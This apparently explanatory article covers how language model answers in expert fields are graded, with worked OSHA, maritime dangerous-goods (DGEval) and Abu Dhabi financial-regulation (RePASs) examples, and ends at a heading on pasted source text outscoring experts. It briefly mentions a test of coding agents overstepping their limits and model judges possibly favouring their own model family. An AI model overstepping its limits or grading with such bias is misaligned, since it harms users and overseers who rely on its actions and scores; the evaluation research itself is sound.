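# Scoring language model answers in expert fields: correctness, reasoning, hallucination and the validity of the graders

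## What is scored in an expert answer, and by whom

Scoring language model answers in expert fields means judging how well a model answers questions that require professional knowledge. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write replies. People now ask these programs questions they once took to a lawyer, doctor or compliance officer, such as whether two chemicals can be stored in the same container or what a financial firm has to report to its regulator. Developers score the answers to compare models, and organisations score them to decide whether staff may rely on a model. The scores can come from a formula, a second language model or a human expert, and they often differ.

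### One answer, five qualities

Many of these questions are compliance checks: someone has to decide whether some facts, a document or a planned action satisfy a stated rule, and name the rule. Take an invented case. A warehouse worker in the United States falls from a ladder, and a hospital admits her the same afternoon for surgery. Her employer asks a model whether it must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, how soon and by what means, and what would have exempted it. The model replies:

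> Yes, you must report the admission to OSHA within 24 hours (29 CFR 1904.7). The injury belongs in your injury records, so you must also report it. OSHA accepts these reports only by telephone.

The real rule is section 1904.39 of the federal regulations on labor, which appears online as eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*. Section 1904.7, which the model cites, is a neighbouring rule, eCFR's *General recording criteria*, on which injuries an employer must enter in its own records. Set against the two rules, the answer comes apart like this:

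| Part of the answer | Finding | Quality at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Report within 24 hours | Right | Correctness |
| Nothing on exemptions | Missing exception: a stay for observation or diagnostic testing alone needs no report | Completeness |
| "Belongs in your injury records, and so you must also report it" | Invalid step | Reasoning quality |
| Reports "only by telephone" | False: employers may also report in person or online | Hallucination, and correctness again |
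| "(29 CFR 1904.7)" | A real section, but not the one that sets the deadline | Groundedness |

Correctness is whether an answer's conclusion and statements are right under the rule or the facts. Reasoning quality is whether each step from the rule and facts to the conclusion is valid and needed. A grader who looks only at the conclusion would give the model's answer about the ladder accident full marks, despite a faulty step. An employer must record any work injury that leads to days away from work, and the model's step would require it to report all of these injuries too, including every sprained ankle that keeps someone at home. The step leads to the right conclusion for the ladder accident but could lead to the wrong one in other cases.

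Completeness is whether the answer includes every requirement, exception or warning that the question calls for. Omissions are hard to catch because there is no sentence to check. The employer asked what would have exempted it, and the table gives only one exemption. The rule also exempts, for example, admissions more than 24 hours after the accident and most traffic accidents on public roads outside construction zones.

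Groundedness means that the cited or supplied source supports the statement, whether or not the statement is true. Here the statement is true and the source exists, so a program that checked only whether section 1904.7 is real would accept the citation, even though the section doesn't support the statement. An answer can also be grounded and wrong, for example when it faithfully reproduces a repealed rule.

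Hallucination is the hardest of the five terms to define. Here it means a statement presented as fact that is false or that its claimed source does not support. Both the telephone sentence and the citation meet this definition. Other definitions would give different counts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from the source and which may still be true. If the grader's only source is section 1904.7, the 24-hour deadline is an extrinsic hallucination, although it is correct. If the source is section 1904.39 instead, it supports the deadline, and the telephone sentence becomes an intrinsic hallucination.

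Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for output unrelated to the source text, and later work widened it to anything false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how these definitions conflict. In its example, a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. A researcher in summarization may call that a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering may not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state what it treats as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes priority in a conflict. On their definition, an answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, and a claim that nobody can check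 counts as unknown. Two hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition. They should also use the same unit, since longer answers tend to raise a rate per answer but not necessarily a rate per claim.

### The graders

The simplest grader is exact match. A program compares the answer, or one field of it, with a stored answer and gives full credit or none. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used it alone. Language models graded answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and people did in 13.0%.

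Exact match suits questions with one short answer, but it can still reject a correct answer. If the stored answer is "24 hours", then "one day" scores zero. Multiple choice avoids that problem, but some of the score can come from patterns in the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, where guessing yields 10%.

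Overlap metrics, such as the commonly used ROUGE, give an answer partial credit for words or phrases it shares with a reference answer written by an expert. Changing "24 hours" to "72 hours" in an otherwise perfect answer barely changes its ROUGE score, while a correct answer in different words loses much of its credit. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, reports that ROUGE correlated with experts' scores of legal summaries at only .13 to .21, where 1 would be perfect. In another study in the survey, on case law analysis, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

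An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Given section 1904.39 and the telephone sentence, it should return "contradiction". Given section 1904.7 and the 24-hour deadline, it should return "neutral". This makes it well suited to testing groundedness, though its results depend on the quality of the source text. To detect the missing exceptions, someone must also run it in the other direction, testing whether each sentence of a reference answer follows from the language model's answer.

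A model judge is a language model that grades answers. It may grade one answer at a time or several together, with or without a reference answer, and return a score, a label or a written explanation (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). Its grading depends heavily on what it is given besides the question and the answer.

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the right answer itself. Chandak and colleagues measured how much a reference helps, using mathematics questions whose answers a program could verify. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, the large model DeepSeek v3's agreement with the verified results was .72 without the reference answer and .98 with it. A model roughly 400 times smaller reached .97 with the reference. On two other sets of questions, which people graded by hand, more than 80% of the errors that strong judges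 made without a reference were wrong answers marked as right. For a compliance question, that is usually the more serious kind of error. However, these results are for questions with a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their hand-graded questions to get such a set, and a question whose answer is full of conditions and exceptions would seldom qualify.

A reference answer helps only if the judge grades by it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and checked whether judges still followed them. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while the later GPT-5 lost at most three points on any set. This matters for compliance because when rules change, a current reference can contradict what a judge learned in training.

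A rubric, a list of criteria with points, also helps the judge. A generic rubric applies the same criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, to every answer, while a task-specific rubric is written for a single question. For the ladder accident, it might award a point for the duty to report, one for the deadline, one for each exemption and one for section 1904.39. The judge then decides several narrow questions, and an answer loses points for omissions. Nagl considers task-specific rubrics the most effective way to increase agreement between model judges and human graders. Every form of model judge still has measurable biases, such as giving longer answers higher scores.

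In pairwise comparison, a human or model grader picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale. Many such choices produce a ranking, but the ranking does not establish whether the best answer is good enough to act on, because one answer wins each comparison even if neither is adequate.

Human experts can recognise a defensible answer that nobody foresaw when writing the reference or the rubric. But they are slow and expensive, so researchers often have them grade a sample and then compare a cheaper grader's scores with theirs.

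### Measuring agreement between graders

The obvious measure is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, gathers 13 studies that reported this share for a judge and human experts. It ran from .66 to .96, with a median of .83. Such figures flatter a grader when most answers deserve the same verdict, since two graders who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

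$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each handed out verdicts at random but kept to their own pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers, each passes 90, and they agree on 90:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
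|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 85 | 5 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 5 |

Both would pass an answer by chance with probability .9 × .9 = .81 and both would fail it with probability .1 × .1 = .01, so $P_e$ is .82. Kappa is then (.90 − .82) / (1 − .82), or about .44.

The bottom row shows why the lower figure is less misleading. B passes five of the ten answers that A fails. If A is the expert and B the automatic grader, half of the bad answers pass despite 90% agreement. A program that passed all 100 answers unread would also agree with A on 90 of them, but its kappa would be 0. If both graders had passed half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of .80. The two measures also differ in real data. One study in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* had a raw agreement of .80 and a kappa of .59.

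Kappa can also be misleading when one verdict is very rare. If two graders each fail one answer in 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98 answers. Chance alone predicts agreement on 98.02, so kappa is −.01. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their limits, one judge reached a kappa of .85 against human annotators on one measure but −.01 and −.02 on two others, where violations hardly occurred. When a judge had almost nothing to find, a kappa near zero is weak evidence about that judge, and the four counts in a table like the one above are more informative.

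Two graders can give similar average scores and still disagree on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, people and a model judge scored the same answers from 0 to 2. For groundedness, the averages were close, at 1.632 for the people and 1.667 for the judge, but weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, was only .40. For correctness, the judge's average was higher, at 1.442 against 1.240, and weighted kappa was .144. The study describes .40 as "moderate" agreement, although on the usual verbal scale it is at the top of "fair" and "moderate" starts at .41.

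For grades on a longer scale, researchers often report a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. It does not measure whether one set is higher overall, so, as Nagl points out, the correlation can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high. If an expert gives three scripts 2, 7 and 11 points and a judge gives them 5, 10 and 14, the correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 4 the judge passes a script that the expert failed. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 model judges on 1,994 answers, each also graded by three people. Of these judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least .80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also agreed with the people about as closely as the people agreed with one another, at an average kappa of .80.

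The intraclass correlation is a common measure of agreement within a panel of graders. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders. Its stricter form counts a harsh grader's lower marks as disagreement, which an ordinary correlation does not.

### Reliability, validity and the human yardstick

All of these figures concern reliability, which is how little a score changes with the grader, the run or the occasion. Validity is how well the evidence supports using a score for a given purpose. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error makes a score unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid. The program that passes every answer unread is perfectly reliable but has no validity. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with evidence that the score measured what it was meant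 to measure, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

Researchers who test a model judge against experts treat the experts as the standard. *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) measured how closely law professors agree when they grade the same answers. Contracts courses at 16 law schools included the same one-hour essay question in their final exams, and the professor at each school submitted five answers. Every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was .58 for a single professor, and the reliability of the average grade across all of them was .96. Klein and Hart considered this high agreement.

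Both numbers describe the same grades. Averaging cancels random disagreement, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ graders from that of one, $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ = .58, the average of three professors' grades would have a reliability of about .81, and the average of sixteen has a reliability of .96. A model judge's measured accuracy therefore depends a good deal on whether it is compared with one professor or with the panel. If one professor differs from the panel only through random disagreement, even a flawless grader would correlate with that professor's grades at only √.58, or about .76, and with the panel's average at about .98. A medical study in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found a starker difference, with a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of the items but with the majority of experts on 51%.

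Markers still disagree about the same script. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts on an 18-point scale. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. With that many markers, the extremes would differ somewhat even if most of the grades were close, but a student cannot choose which marker reads the script.

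Averaging experts' grades does not remove errors that the experts share. The professors' average grade correlated .56 with the length of the answer and .25 with the quality of the handwriting. Length may be a valid influence, since a longer answer can cover more legal issues, but the influence of handwriting is harder to justify. Klein and Hart also asked two laymen to grade the essays, and the laymen's average grades correlated .63 with the professors' average. Combining a student's law school admission test score with the length of the answer, which requires no reading of its legal content, gave a slightly higher correlation of .68.

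So a grader's scores can correlate fairly well with experts' grades for reasons other than expertise. Chehbouni and colleagues argue more generally that researchers defend model judges mainly by their correlation with human grades, and that this defence holds only to the extent that the human grades are valid. Nagl attributes the problem to two ideas of what a grade is. Researchers in language processing tend to treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade. In examination law, by contrast, a grade is the application of a stated standard, with reasons, to an answer that may legitimately differ from the reference. The combination of test score and length predicts human grades on contracts essays fairly well, but it cannot identify any rule that a student got wrong.

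## Dangerous goods at sea: right answers without the rule behind them

Ships carry chemicals, batteries and explosives under the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code, which the International Maritime Organization revises every two years. The code is hundreds of pages long, and its goods list has more than 3,000 entries. Its stowage rules determine where on a vessel a substance may go, for example on deck only or away from living quarters. Its segregation rules determine which goods must stay apart because they could react in a leak or fire, including whether two chemicals may share a container. A packer who gets this wrong puts everyone who later handles the container at risk.

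*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) introduced DGEval, the first benchmark for this code, in August 2026. Six of the seven authors work for Hazcheck, which belongs to the National Cargo Bureau, a non-profit inspection and certification body. Hazcheck wrote the course questions, curated the goods list, employs the experts who set the weights and holds the human exam results. It also sells software for checking dangerous goods declarations, which the bureau recommends for verifying AI answers in its announcement of the study (NCB, 2026). The questions and answer key are secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the key.

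### Four ways of asking

| Part | What the model has to do | Questions | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose among the options that human course candidates see | 520 | Program |
| Open answers | Answer course questions without the options | 360 | Model judge |
| Table lookup | Supply a name, number or property from the goods list | 485 | Program |
| Rule location | Name the chapter and section of the code that hold the answer | 313 | Program |

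The multiple-choice questions come from Hazcheck's online courses. One asks for the purpose of the United Nations packaging specification scheme, with four options. For the open part, Thomas and colleagues removed the options and dropped questions that make no sense without them, such as those beginning "Which of these". A lookup question might ask for the official shipping name of UN0004, which is ammonium picrate, or for the stowage category of a given substance. The rule-location questions also come from the courses, usually with their answer options, but the model has to say where in the code the relevant rule appears instead of answering the question.

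The 13 models are six commercial ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, six open-weight ones from Google, Meta and Qwen, and LLaMarine, a Llama model with further training on maritime texts. Thomas and colleagues ran many of them at several "thinking" levels, which control how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, making 35 configurations in all. They asked each configuration every question once, in April and May 2026. Because they did not repeat the runs, a gap of a point or two between configurations may be due to chance.

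### From answers to a total

A question with one right answer earns 1 or 0. Where several answers are right, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{k}{\max(n, m)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of right answers, $m$ is the number the model gives and $k$ is how many of those are right. For example, the goods list gives the liquid trichlorosilane two subsidiary hazards, flammable and corrosive. A model that names both scores 1. Naming only "corrosive" scores 1/2, and naming both plus "toxic" scores 2/3. "Corrosive and toxic" also scores 1/2, so a model that gives one correct hazard can guess the other without lowering its score.

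An invented hazard usually leads to needless precautions, while an omitted one can put incompatible goods side by side. The gap between scores of 2/3 and 1/2 hardly reflects this difference in risk. Refusals score 0, like wrong answers, although a refusal at least sends the user to another source and a confident wrong answer may not. Anthropic's two models refused four questions, on subjects such as pathogens and inhalation toxicity.

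Thomas and colleagues then weighted the scores by danger. Two Hazcheck experts rated each of 20 course topics from 1 to 10 and resolved their disagreements by discussion, and a topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. They rated the fields of the goods list in the same way, except that the UN number and the shipping name received a fixed 25% each, which left half of the score for the other 14 fields. Segregation fared very differently in the two exercises:

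| Item | Expert rating | Share of the part's score |
|---|---|---|
| Course topic: segregation within a container | 10 | 6.8% |
| Course topic: segregation on board | 9 | 6.1% |
| Course topic: classification procedures | 10 | 6.8% |
| Goods list: segregation code | 2 | 2.6% |
| Goods list: segregation group | 1 | 1.3% |
| Goods list: primary hazard class | 10 | 12.8% |

Segregation depends first on the hazard class, which has the top rating, and the segregation columns add requirements for particular substances. This gives some support to the low ratings, but a packer who knows the class and misses the added requirement can still load the container wrongly.

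The total score depends heavily on the weights. Averaged over all configurations, models scored 74.3% on the primary hazard class and 25.5% on the segregation code. With the goods list's ratings of 10 and 2 as weights, the two fields average 66.2%. But classification procedures and segregation within a container were both rated 10 as course topics, and with equal weights the average falls to 49.9%.

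Weighting by danger also does not prevent a model with a dangerous gap in its knowledge from scoring well overall. A model that got every stowage and segregation field wrong and everything else right would score 91% on the lookup part. On multiple choice, a model that missed every question in the four topics devoted to stowage and segregation, and no others, would score 77%. Both scores are above the courses' pass mark of 75%.

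### What the models scored

| Model (thinking level) | Multiple choice | Open answers | Table lookup | Rule location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 95.8% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 90.7% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 72.1% | 78.8% | 83.7% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (none) | 66.2% | 44.1% | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| LLaMarine (none) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 20.0% | 3.4% |
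| Mean of 35 configurations | 65.7% | 59.1% | 54.9% | 14.2% |

The benchmark's overall score is the plain average of its four parts, which is about 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that scored 77% on every part would get the same overall score, although it would be much worse than Gemini at answering questions and much better at finding rules.

LLaMarine did about as well as Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. NCB calls Llama 3.3 LLaMarine's "unmodified base model", but LLaMarine is built on the older Llama 3.1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the maritime training.

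Thomas and colleagues compare the multiple-choice scores with a human average of 83.8%, which they had to estimate because Hazcheck's platform does not record scores below 75%. The recorded scores average 88.4%. The platform also allows unlimited attempts, and counting only each candidate's first recorded attempt at each module lowers the average to 87.7%. To estimate the missing failures, Thomas and colleagues set aside the perfect scores, about 11% of the passes, and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the rest. They then extended the curve below 75%, where it places 21.4% of all candidates. The mean of the fitted distribution, calculated from its two parameters, is 8.91 / (8.91 + 1.93), or 82.2%, and including the perfect scores raises the average to 83.8%.

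More than a fifth of the candidates in this estimate therefore have no recorded scores, and the mean depends on the choice of curve. Thomas and colleagues call the figure approximate. This uncertainty matters less because all six configurations that beat 83.8% (three of Gemini 3.1 Pro and three of GPT-5.5) also beat the uncorrected 88.4%.

The candidates ranged from newcomers to experienced staff, and they took the test straight after the course material, without the code. Thomas and colleagues expect them to do considerably better at work, where they could look up the rules. The best models therefore recall more than people who have just taken a course, but this does not establish that the models would check a shipment better than someone with the code open.

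**Stowage and segregation.** On multiple-choice questions, the configurations averaged 49–50% on stowage and on segregation aboard ship, compared with 82–85% on the three easiest topics, which cover classification and documentation. These averages include some very small models and count others up to five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a narrower gap, scoring 98.8% on the questions relevant to packers and 94.8% on those for ship loaders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest thinking level would pass overall with 75.5%, just above the pass mark, but would fail for the two roles that work with the cargo on the vessel, with 70.8% on the ship loaders' questions and 73.5% on the ship operators'.

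The lookup part reveals a weakness in the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that does not show in its multiple-choice score. The model got every primary hazard class right but scored only 51.5% on stowage codes, which contain conditions such as keeping a substance away from heat. The stowage field has a weight of 2.6%, so these errors took only about 1.2 points off the model's lookup score of 89.6%.

### How much the answer options help

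Open questions are closer to real use than multiple choice, because people who ask a chatbot about cargo don't give it four options that include the right answer. In DGEval, models score about 6.5 points lower on average on open questions than on multiple choice, and some open-weight models score more than 20 points lower. Format may not explain the whole gap, because the open part also has fewer questions and a model judge grades it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on open questions than on multiple choice at four of its five thinking levels.

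Studies that keep the questions the same give a cleaner estimate of how much accuracy falls without answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that without the options in *GPQA-Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average accuracy of 11 models fell from 66% to 51%, and that of the best model from 91% to 77%. A panel of five model judges graded the open answers and counted ties as wrong, which may account for a little of the drop. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models either chose an answer to a calculation or computed it. Computing lowered accuracy by 12 to 39 points, even after a correction for lucky guesses and with credit for any result within 20% of the right one. Faulty answer keys in the original test account for part of that range. The loss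 also varies with the model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a gap of about 11 points for the strongest models and 21 for the weakest on questions about the news.

But options do not always make a question easier. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both formats, with the same patient, image and clinical question. Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, 16 differed between the formats, and in ten of those the model failed the multiple-choice version and passed the open one. On one cervical spine case, only one model passed with options, while all seven passed without them. Six cases are too few to estimate an average effect, but they are enough to show that subtracting a fixed number of points from a multiple-choice score does not reliably predict how a model will answer an open question. For a shipping firm, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86.0% is therefore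 more relevant than its 95.8%, if the judge's grades are sound.

### Knowing the answer without the rule

A compliance check has to name the rule as well as reach a verdict, and every model did worst at naming the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a weighted score of 36.8% on this task and GPT-5.5 had 30.5%. No open-weight model reached 7%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro answers these 313 questions correctly about as often as it does the full multiple-choice set, then for at least 59% of them it can pick the right answer but cannot locate the rule in the code.

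An answer without the section number may well be correct, but the user can't quickly confirm it. Someone with the number can open the code, read the conditions and exceptions around the rule, and show an inspector the provision. Without it, they have to search hundreds of pages or trust the model. The answer also may not come from the code itself. Publishers sell the code instead of posting it freely, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that models learned much of its content from guidance, training material and commentary that paraphrase it. A model could also infer from general chemistry that two substances react, and still miss a requirement that exists only in the code.

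This part has no human baseline, so the low scores don't show that the models do worse than experienced packers, who may know a rule without remembering its number. The models also had to locate the rule in a separate task, so the scores don't measure how often a citation in an actual answer would be wrong. Still, they imply that a section number these models produce from memory is weak support for any claim.

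A similar problem appears in law. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) found that models without access to sources rarely recovered the authorities a court opinion relied on. SaulLM-54B, a model with extra legal training, was the best at detecting errors in citations, but that training did not solve the recall problem.

Web search seems the obvious remedy. Thomas and colleagues tried it with three small commercial models, at their lowest thinking level, on two of the four parts:

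| Model | Multiple choice, without → with search | Table lookup, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% → 51.0% | 63.7% → 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.9% → 72.2% | 67.9% → 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.6% → 53.2% | 32.2% → 81.9% |

With search, lookup scores rose by 25 points on average, while multiple-choice scores barely changed on average, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost seven points on them. Search made lookups 538 times as expensive for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but barely more expensive for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A web page can state a property of a listed substance in full, whereas a question about procedure may require several provisions. Thomas and colleagues did not test search on rule location, where it might help most. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranked 33 models on Thai law with and without a statute search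 tool, and 27 of them improved with it while six got worse.

The right section number can lead to the wrong rule if the text has changed, and a grader that checks only section numbers would not notice the error. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave models the correct section of Thai law in either the version that applied on the day of the court's decision or the current one. The current text lowered scores by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale where the rule itself had changed, but made no difference where only the wording had changed.

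The IMDG Code will soon have this problem. The International Maritime Organization adopted version 43-26 in May 2026, with new provisions on batteries and electric vehicles, according to *IMO MSC 111*, a meeting summary by the ship classification society DNV. Shippers may use it from 1 January 2027 and must use it from 1 January 2028. During 2027 an answer could therefore be right under one valid version and wrong under the other, and a grader would have to know which version the question is based on. DGEval contains few questions that depend on a particular version, because Hazcheck keeps most of those in a separate refresher course. That makes its scores less sensitive to a model's training date, but also a poor measure of whether the model's knowledge of the Code is current.

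### Did anyone check the judge?

Programs graded three parts of DGEval against an answer key. Thomas and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, to grade the open answers as correct (1 point), partially correct (0.5) or incorrect (0).

To validate the judge, they gave it a different task. It rated 30 open answers from each of three strong models from 1 to 5 on five criteria (factual accuracy, completeness, relevance and conciseness, clarity, and coherence) and explained each rating in writing. They then drew 100 of the 450 ratings at random. Two Hazcheck experts read each rating with its explanation and scored their agreement from 1 to 5, with a 4 or 5 counting as acceptance. One expert accepted 74% of the ratings and the other 71%.

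The study's design cannot support Thomas and colleagues' conclusion that the judge "tracks human grading closely", because the experts never graded the answers themselves. They also never reviewed the verdicts of correct, partial or incorrect that determine the benchmark's scores. Three of the five qualities concern relevance or style, so only about 40 of the 100 ratings would have concerned accuracy or completeness. Experts could accept many of a judge's ratings because it recognised clear prose, even if it also passed answers with the wrong stowage category. Since all the answers came from strong models, the sample probably contained few of the serious errors that a judge most needs to catch.

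The experts also saw the judge's rating before forming their own view. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this can matter by having 410 people label the themes of conversation excerpts. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score (which penalises both missed and superfluous labels) of .47 against labels from people who worked alone, and .79 against labels from people who had first seen GPT-4's suggestions. The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and dangerous goods experts may be harder to sway. Any such effect would raise the acceptance rate, yet the experts still withheld endorsement from more than a quarter of the ratings.

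The procedure comes from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge Models for 5W1H Extraction Evaluation* (Cassola-Bacallao, Morales-Donaire and colleagues, 2026), a study of who-what-when-where summaries of Spanish news. Journalists who had the full article accepted between 98% and 99.8% of the ratings, depending on the judge. The judge rated the same six qualities that the study set out to measure, including faithfulness to the source. DGEval's validation left out faithfulness, which may be the most important of the six for a compliance question.

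Thomas and colleagues also report how well the two experts agreed. Their weighted kappa was .79 on whether the judge's ratings were valid, which indicates that they reacted to the ratings in similar ways but does not measure the judge's agreement with either of them. Kappa was only .12 on whether the explanations were precise, plausible or incorrect. One expert called 73% of the explanations precise and the other 78%, but they often disagreed about which ones. They gave the same verdict on 66 of 100 explanations, when chance alone would produce about 61.

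Thomas and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the lopsided distribution of verdicts. That account fits the news study better, where journalists agreed on 97% of the explanations but reached a kappa of .39 because they called nearly all of them precise. The dangerous goods experts disagreed about a third of the time, so their approval of the explanations is poor evidence that the judge's reasons are sound.

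The validation shows only that two specialists found most of the judge's general ratings of good models' answers acceptable. It does not estimate how often the judge passes a wrong answer. To estimate that, experts would have to grade a sample of the open answers, including some from weak models, as correct, partial or incorrect without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The judge may also have favoured the top-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, since both come from Google and model judges can favour their own family. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test for it. On the three parts that used no judge, Gemini's best score leads the nearest rival by 5.1 points on multiple choice, 5.9 on lookup and 6.3 on rule location, compared with 6.5 on open answers. Its first place therefore does not depend on the judge, though favouritism could still have inflated its score of 86.0%.

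## Financial regulation in Abu Dhabi: a compliance metric that rewards copying

The models in the shipping study mostly answered from memory and rarely located the rule behind an answer. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages in the rulebook and the model writes its answer from them. A grader can then compare the answer with those passages, sentence by sentence, without a reference answer. *RegNLP in Action* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a metric of this kind for financial regulation, the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score, or RePASs. Within months, two teams in a public competition found that pasting the source text back as the answer scored higher than human experts' answers.

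### The questions

The rules come from Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone in the United Arab Emirates with its own regulator. They total about 640,000 words across 40 documents. Gokhan and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo one or more passages at a time and had it write questions a compliance officer might ask the regulator. A small entailment model then removed passages that did not fit their question. The resulting dataset, ObliQA, links 27,869 questions to the passages that should answer them, but has no reference answers. About three quarters of the questions rest on a single passage.

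Experts reviewed a small sample and approved all of the questions, but judged only 86% of the passages relevant. *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations* (Gokhan and Briscoe, 2025) added a language model check for a later dataset of questions that need several passages, and this check removed about 20% of the passages that the entailment filter had let through. RePASs uses the same small entailment model as the original filter. These error rates don't apply directly to RePASs, because a question is not a claim and so cannot really follow from a passage. They are still a reason to test the model on answers before relying on it.

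### From sentences to a score

RePASs starts by pairing every sentence of the passages with every sentence of the answer. For each pair, the entailment model estimates the probability that the answer sentence follows from the passage sentence and the probability that it contradicts it. Only the highest value of each kind counts for an answer sentence, and the metric averages these over the $N$ sentences of the answer:

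$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j P_{\text{entail}}(p_j, a_i) \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j P_{\text{contradict}}(p_j, a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is a sentence of the answer and $p_j$ is a sentence of the passages. Taking the maximum is reasonable for support, since one source sentence can be enough to support a claim. But an answer sentence that correctly combines two provisions may get a low score because neither provision supports all of it. For contradiction, taking the maximum means that one false alarm among dozens of source sentences gives a correct sentence a bad score.

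The next step looks for omissions. A classifier picks out the passage sentences that state obligations. Gokhan and colleagues trained it on rulebook sentences that an automated process using GPT-4 Turbo had extracted and labelled. A larger entailment model then works in the opposite direction, testing whether each obligation follows from some sentence of the answer. If the highest probability exceeds .7, the obligation counts as covered. The coverage score $OC$ is the share of obligations that pass this test, and the composite is

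$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{E - C + OC + 1}{3}$$

Suppose, in an invented case, that the search returns this passage: "A firm must report a suspicious transaction to the regulator without delay. It must keep a record of the report for six years." A model answers in two sentences, and the entailment model returns these values:

| Answer sentence | Best entailment | Best contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| "You must report the transaction to the regulator without delay." | .95 | .02 |
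| "You must keep a record of the report for three years." | .03 | .90 |

$E$ is .49, $C$ is .46 and the answer covers one of two obligations, so RePASs is (.49 − .46 + .50 + 1) / 3, or .51. If the model had left out the second sentence, the score would have been (.95 − .02 + .50 + 1) / 3, or .81. Omitting the duty to keep records therefore scores far higher than misstating how long to keep them, although either answer could lead the firm to break the rule. Copying the passage word for word would score close to 1.

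The 1 in the formula keeps the result from going below zero, but it also adds 1/3 to every score. An answer with no support, no contradiction and no coverage scores (0 − 0 + 0 + 1) / 3, or one third. A remark such as "Compliance deserves careful attention" would score close to that. An answer would have to contradict the passages in every sentence to score 0.

### Pasting beats the experts

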